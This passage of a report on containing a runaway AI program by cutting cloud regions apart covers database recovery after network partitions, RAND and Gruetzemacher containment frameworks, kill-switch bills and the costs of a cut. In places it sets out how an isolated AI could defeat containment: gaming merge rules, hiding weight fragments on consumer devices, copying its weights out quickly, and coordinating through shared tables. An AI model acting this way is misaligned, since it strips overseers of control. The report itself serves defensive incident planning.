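| 16:24 | The replicas have caught up |
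| 23:03 | GitHub has cleared its backlog and declares the site healthy |

The backups were in a remote cloud store, and some databases held several terabytes. The replicas took longer to catch up than the two hours forecast because they slowed down over time and because load rose as the working day began in Europe and then the United States. People saw different data depending on which replica answered. More than five million webhook events had piled up, and about 200,000 expired and were lost before engineers noticed the time limit and raised it.

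The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the cut. GitHub's choice still looks right, since a quicker recovery would have put half an hour of users' work at risk to save a few seconds' worth. GitHub reported that no user data was ultimately lost, though staff were still reconciling the stranded writes by hand. Users had already repeated some of those writes, so replaying the whole log would have created duplicates.

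Afterwards GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries across regions. That makes reconnection much easier, because only one side takes writes. It also means a deliberate cut would leave the isolated primary running and stop writes everywhere else.

### Regions that all accept writes

DynamoDB's default global tables send their backlogs automatically and resolve conflicts by timestamp. AWS notes that its monitoring and audit logs don't record these conflicts, so nobody gets a list of the lost writes.

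Running totals are the worst affected. AWS gives the example of a financial firm that adds up each customer's debit card purchases to calculate cash-back rewards. Suppose a total stands at 500 when the links go down. The customer then spends 40 through one region and later 60 through the other, which leaves totals of 540 and 560. DynamoDB keeps the later total, 560, although the correct figure is 600.

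Errors can be worse for transfers, because DynamoDB copies the items in a transaction separately. Suppose account A holds 100 and account B holds nothing. Ireland moves 80 from A to B, and an hour later Virginia, which still shows 100 in A, pays out 10. The merge takes A from Virginia, at 90, and B from Ireland, at 80. The accounts now hold 170 in total instead of 90.

Other products give customers more control. In Cosmos DB accounts that write in several regions, the latest timestamp wins by default, except that a deletion always beats a change. Customers can instead supply a merge procedure or have Microsoft collect the conflicts for their own program to resolve. Hazelcast, an in-memory store, merges the cluster with fewer machines into the larger one. According to Hazelcast's *Split-Brain Recovery*, the default rule for most data keeps the larger cluster's entries and adds only those it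 lacks. Locks held in the smaller cluster are lost.

### Inspecting the isolated side first

Automatic merging is convenient after a flood or a broken cable, but if the links were cut deliberately to contain a program, that program may still be on one side, and reconnecting would restore its network access. AWS says DynamoDB tables resynchronize without any special action, so anything the program wrote would also spread without anyone's approval. RabbitMQ can hold messages until a majority returns, so the program's commands could go out when the links come back up.

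Several of the merge rules also pick a winner by something that a program on the isolated side might control. The table's last column is an inference from the published rules.

| System | What wins the merge | How an isolated program could win |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, default mode | The latest write to each item | Rewrite every item just before the links return |
| Cosmos DB, with a number chosen by the customer | The highest number, or any deletion | Write enormous numbers, or delete items |
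| Hazelcast | The cluster with more machines | Start more machines |
| RabbitMQ before version 4.3, in "autoheal" mode | The side with the most connected clients | Open more connections |

The RabbitMQ 4.2 manual gives better advice for repairs by hand, which is to choose the side you trust most and accept losing changes made elsewhere.

Investigators therefore have to inspect copies of the isolated disks while the links are still down, using machines with no route out. They would look for new accounts, new members in consensus groups, scheduled jobs and unsent messages. They should check the period well before the cut too, since the program may have been active earlier. They also need to stop or rebuild the running machines and cancel credentials that the region issued.

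Inspection cannot prove that a region is clean, so it is safer to wipe it and rebuild it from the trusted side, as AWS does with Aurora's storage. But this discards what honest users recorded during the cut. A hospital could recover its records by exporting them as plain data and re-entering them on the trusted side, where staff or software can check each one. DynamoDB customers have a cruder option: they can disable the region in their account. After 20 hours, AWS permanently turns the tables there into separate ones, so if the links stay down until then, there should be nothing to merge.

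### The order of work

MySQL's *InnoDB ClusterSet Repair and Rejoin* describes how to repair databases spread over several clusters. Operators check the state of each cluster, block writes to the one that might have diverged, resolve the differences, repair the membership and only then let the cluster rejoin. Operators can follow much the same order to end a deliberate isolation, once the inspection is done.

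1. **Decide which side is authoritative.** The side that kept its quorum is the natural choice, because it has every committed write and its users have acted on them. MySQL's advice is to look for the server with the most, the newest or the most important transactions. These tests can disagree with trust. If three of five voters were in the isolated region, that side has the complete history and is also the one under suspicion. The planner might then accept its log up to the cut and examine later entries one at a time. A wrong choice produces no error message, only customers who ask where their orders went.

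2. **Keep the other side read-only.** MySQL can block either writes or all traffic. Blocking only writes lets a hospital consult its records, but it also leaves them open to the runaway program, so blocking everything makes more sense until the inspection is over. If the log on the blocked side still grows, something is getting around the block.

3. **Compare the logs.** MySQL numbers each transaction, so a server's history fits in a short list of ranges that someone could read out over the telephone. In a test described in a bug report to MySQL, an old cluster came back with 37 transactions that the new primary lacked, and MySQL refused to readmit it, reporting "Errant transactions detected". All 37 turned out to be housekeeping entries about the software that routes requests. Staff should save a copy of any extra writes, then find out which ones users have since repeated. According to MySQL's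 *Inconsistent Transaction Sets (GTID Sets) in InnoDB ClusterSet Clusters*, the safest repair for a single server is to replace its data with a copy from the best one.

4. **Restore the links.** Opening them for database traffic alone gives the replicas time to catch up before users arrive. All the routes between two regions should open together, because a half-open network can set off endless elections. Machines that have been switched off should start only after the links work. Microsoft warns that if an operator has forced a minority to run, restarting machines that can't reach it may form a majority of their own, and each site then has a primary.

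5. **Check the membership.** The list of voters should match one saved before the cut. A stranger on the list, a missing voter or a second leader means that somebody changed the group during the isolation. Reconnection doesn't always cure a split. In RabbitMQ before version 4.3, the two sides stayed apart after the network recovered unless the customer had chosen a setting to deal with it, and the status command listed the partition.

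6. **Allow writes.** It is tempting to do this as soon as the primary works, but GitHub's users were still getting contradictory answers five hours after that point. Queued work should go out slowly, after someone has checked its expiry limits and removed orders that no longer make sense.

Operators can rehearse much of this. DynamoDB customers can't control the links between regions, but AWS offers a fault-injection service that pauses replication to and from a chosen region. The slow steps need to be rehearsed at full scale. GitHub tested its backup restores every day but had never had to rebuild a whole cluster from backups before that night.

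## Deciding whether a regional cut is worth its cost

GitHub needed a day to recover from a 43-second network cut, so a planner needs a good reason to make one on purpose instead of using measures that stop a runaway program more directly and do less harm to everyone else.

### Isolation in plans for AI incidents

The most drastic form of isolation is to shut down the whole internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three ways to do this in an extreme case, where an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe.

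| Method | What a government would have to control | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to one another | Nearly all the large backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of DNS, the internet's address book | 12 operators, nine of them based in the US | Numerical addresses, and for about a day most names, from stored copies |
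| Unplug exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

Disabling the 10 or 20 largest internet exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer finds the obstacles formidable and full success unlikely. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would at best contain the AI system, and that people would still have to eradicate it without using the internet.

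Vermeer also notes that large content companies often own private links, and even undersea cables, that bypass the public exchanges. The voters of a cloud provider's own databases probably communicate over such links. An internet shutdown might therefore cut ordinary users off from those databases while the databases keep their quorum and still accept writes from nearby programs.

The paper covers only measures with global reach that the US could take alone and at short notice. Vermeer therefore leaves out cutting power to data centres and dividing networks into parts that can't reach one another (network segmentation), although both are probably essential to an overall strategy.

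*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre. Class 1 includes segmenting or shutting down networks and closing cloud regions. Class 2 measures shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. A cut between regions would belong in Class 1.

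Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system works against human control. For accidents, the framework recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Quorum loss also acts automatically and resets quickly. It could help if AI agents in two regions were driving each other into a damaging loop, because the loop would end when they lost contact.

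A database frozen by quorum loss starts accepting writes as soon as the links return, which is a weakness when the cut is meant to contain an AI system that resists control. Gruetzemacher wants containment to stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, since lifting it earlier means starting over. The system might, for example, have hidden pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that reassembles them once the news reports that restrictions are easing. The database would recover whether or not anyone had looked for these copies.

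RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learned a week later that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. They regarded isolating potentially compromised data centres as a "no-regret" measure, worth taking whoever was behind the attack. But they doubted that the US could shut down such systems on a large scale, and they wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first. Having nothing better, they started from the government's general list of critical sectors. The exercises show what officials would try in a crisis, but they are weak evidence that it would work.

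Neither Vermeer nor Gruetzemacher assesses quorum loss as a containment measure, so the case for or against it has to rest on how databases behave and on past outages.

### Who could order the cut, and who could make it

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

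A separate Senate bill from John Kennedy would let the companies control the kill switch. Kennedy tried to fast-track it on 16 September, but Rand Paul objected that the requirement was so broad it might cover search engines and medical software (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

Lieu and Moran's bill applies to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud provider that sells access to such a system could meet all three conditions. A provider that only rents out the machines on which a customer runs the system probably wouldn't, because the customer operates it.

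This leaves a gap for escaped copies. The bill treats an AI system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control. But if the system then ran a copy of itself on rented machines, the order would go to its developer, who might have no access to those machines.

The bill doesn't mention network links either. It lists stopping the model from answering requests, ending or suspending users' access, and shutting the system down. But the department could order any proportionate action, so a lawyer might argue that this includes a network cut. Even then, the order could go only to a company that met the three conditions.

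The government may already have other legal tools. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their advanced hacking abilities, and calls this an awkward use of the law.

The cloud provider would have to carry out a regional cut, whoever orders it, because it runs the private links between its regions. That makes a regional cut far easier than Vermeer's internet shutdown, which needs the cooperation of many companies in many countries. But if the provider cuts only its private links, its regions may still be able to reach one another over the public internet. To isolate a region fully, it has to block that route too, which also shuts out the region's ordinary users. Even then, the provider can't stop a program that has already rented machines from another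 provider.

A customer that runs its own replicated database can make a much smaller cut by using firewall rules to separate the database's voters, which freezes only that customer's data. This would help if the customer knew that the runaway program depended on the database, but then the customer could also shut the database down.

### What a backbone cut cost Meta

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, now Meta, accidentally disconnected all of its data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explained that engineers were doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links the data centres, when they issued a command to assess its available capacity. The command took down every connection. An auditing tool should have stopped it but had a bug.

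The loss of the backbone then set off an automatic stop at Facebook's smaller sites, which run the DNS servers that the rest of the internet uses to find the company's services. These servers are designed to treat losing contact with the data centres as a sign that their own connection is faulty, and to stop announcing their addresses. That is sensible when one site has a fault, but this time every site lost contact at once and they all withdrew, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

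Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) reports that the outage affected more than seven billion accounts, a figure that must count many people more than once. It lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022), a talk by Richard, a Meta employee.

The engineers spent much of that time regaining access. They couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working because they relied on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them both in getting in and in working on the machines, which are hard to modify even with physical access.

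Cutting off a region to contain an AI system could also block remote access for the investigators who need to find the program and shut it down. A provider can reduce this risk by stationing staff inside the data centres beforehand, with tools that work without the backbone. It would also have to test its emergency network with the backbone off, since Facebook's failed when the company needed it.

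Bringing the services back was also risky. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts in individual data centres, and a sudden surge of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook restored the load gradually, helped by its regular drills of taking a whole data centre or region offline, though it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

Most of the drop in power use probably came from servers that no longer received requests from users. A runaway program that creates its own work would have kept its machines busy, so the drop doesn't show that the cut stopped programs in general.

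### Who else would pay

A cloud provider's cut would also affect customers with no part in the incident, whereas Facebook's outage mainly stopped its own products. Suppose a hospital group keeps its records in a database with two voters in each of two regions and a witness in a third, and the provider isolates one of the two main regions. Hospitals whose programs run elsewhere keep working, but a clinic whose programs run only in the isolated region can't record a prescription, although all its machines work. If the provider separates all three regions, none of the hospitals can record prescriptions.

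The runaway program may be running in the same building as the clinic's software, and if it is prepared for a cut, it can avoid the freeze by keeping its data in a regional database. The customers most exposed to a freeze are therefore those who spread their voters across regions to survive an outage.

Losses also grow with time. Gruetzemacher expects that disrupting digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply chain shocks. The framework therefore recommends preparing food, medical and power supplies in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to act when they need to if they know the harm will be manageable.

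### Other ways to stop a program

A provider can stop the program's machines, shut down every machine in a region, or revoke the credentials the program uses to access cloud services. The table compares these options with a regional cut. Its entries are rough estimates for a provider that still controls its own systems.

| | Cut links between regions | Stop known machines | Shut down a whole region | Revoke credentials |
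|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Links go down in seconds, but programs may run for months | Minutes, once somebody has a list | Minutes to hours | Minutes, though some issued credentials work until they expire |
| Reach | Traffic between regions and databases with voters on both sides | Only the machines on the list | Every machine in the region | Requests that need the provider's permission |
| Harm to others | Customers who need the links or the frozen databases | Little, if the list is right | Every customer in the region | Programs that share the credentials |
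| Reversal | Links return quickly, but data may take hours or days | Restart, with unsaved work lost | Restart in stages, with unsaved work lost | Issue new credentials |

Of these measures, only stopping machines, whether a few or a whole region, reliably ends a calculation already in memory. If investigators know which machines the program uses, they can stop those machines and have little reason to cut off a region. Before stopping them, investigators should copy the machines' memory if they can, because it may hold evidence of where else the program has gone.

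If they don't know, the closest alternative to a cut is shutting down the region. Like a cut, a shutdown needs no list, and it stops self-contained programs that a cut would leave running. But it also stops local services that would have survived a cut, such as a hospital system whose data is all in one region. Vermeer suggests cutting power to a data centre cluster or region instead of far more destructive measures, such as an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon.

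Revoking a program's cloud account credentials is useful while the program is still trying to expand, because it needs them to start more machines. Revoking them doesn't interrupt what its existing machines are computing.

The order of these steps matters because a cut can block the others. AWS manages permissions from Northern Virginia, so if it isolated Frankfurt before revoking a credential, the change probably wouldn't reach Frankfurt, and the program there could keep using the credential. An operator outside the region might also be unable to stop its machines. The provider should therefore revoke credentials and stop known machines before it cuts the links, or keep a separate management connection open.

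### The case for a cut

A cut can slow the copying of a model to another region. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, a program could send it in about 11 minutes. If the cut left only a satellite connection of 100 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about 18 hours, which might give investigators enough time to find the machines sending it.

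Coordination is harder to stop, because an instruction of a few kilobytes passes over the satellite link almost instantly. A cut has to be nearly complete to keep copies of a program from working together. It would also have to include replicated databases, since one copy could write a message to a shared table and a copy in another region could read it.

Operators can also cut off a region without identifying the program or getting a response from it. In the first hour of an incident, investigators may know that something in a region is attacking other systems without knowing which of a million machines it runs on. Cutting the region off could limit the damage while they look.

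Most of the benefit of a regional cut comes from blocking traffic. The freeze adds to it only if the program needs to write to a database that has lost its quorum, so a planner shouldn't count on the freeze unless an inventory shows that the program depends on such a database.

### The case against

The 11-minute transfer also counts against the cut, because a government is unlikely to detect an incident, identify it and instruct a provider that quickly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains substantial control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold agreed in advance, discussing whether to act could take longer than the transfer itself.

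A late cut may isolate one copy of an AI system and leave others running outside the region. Gruetzemacher points out that such measures assume the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated one may have spread to consumer devices. Cutting more regions would do little to stop those copies and would make it harder for the people hunting them to communicate.

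A regional cut leaves the region's machines and power in place, unlike the strikes on AWS in the Middle East. If the region can run on its own, as a sovereign cloud is meant to, the program there keeps nearly everything it had.

The freeze is also easy to foresee. A program that can read database documentation can find out which of its services would stop and move them in advance. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment might deter an AI system from trying to escape, but a measure that the system can easily prepare for is a poor deterrent.

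### Putting numbers on the decision

Gruetzemacher proposes setting a higher threshold for using classes of measures that would do more damage. A planner also has to consider the chance that a measure fails and what less damaging steps would achieve alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regional cut would cost other customers $400 million. Stopping the machines on the provider's list of suspects has an 80% chance of ending the incident, and adding the cut raises this to 85%. Because the cut adds only five percentage points, it is worth $400 million only if failing to end the incident would cause more than $8 billion of harm.

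If nobody has a list and nothing else is ready, the same cut might raise the chance of ending the incident from zero to 30%, and it would be worth making if the threatened harm exceeded about $1.3 billion. If shutting down the region would cost $700 million, $300 million more than the cut, and had a 60% chance of success, it would be the better option once the threatened harm exceeded $1 billion. The shutdown would therefore be better than the cut whenever the cut would be worth making.

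The ranking could change if a cut were much less disruptive, for instance because the provider could isolate a few buildings or a single customer's accounts. It could also change if the program actually depended on a database with voters in several regions. A provider can check both before an incident.
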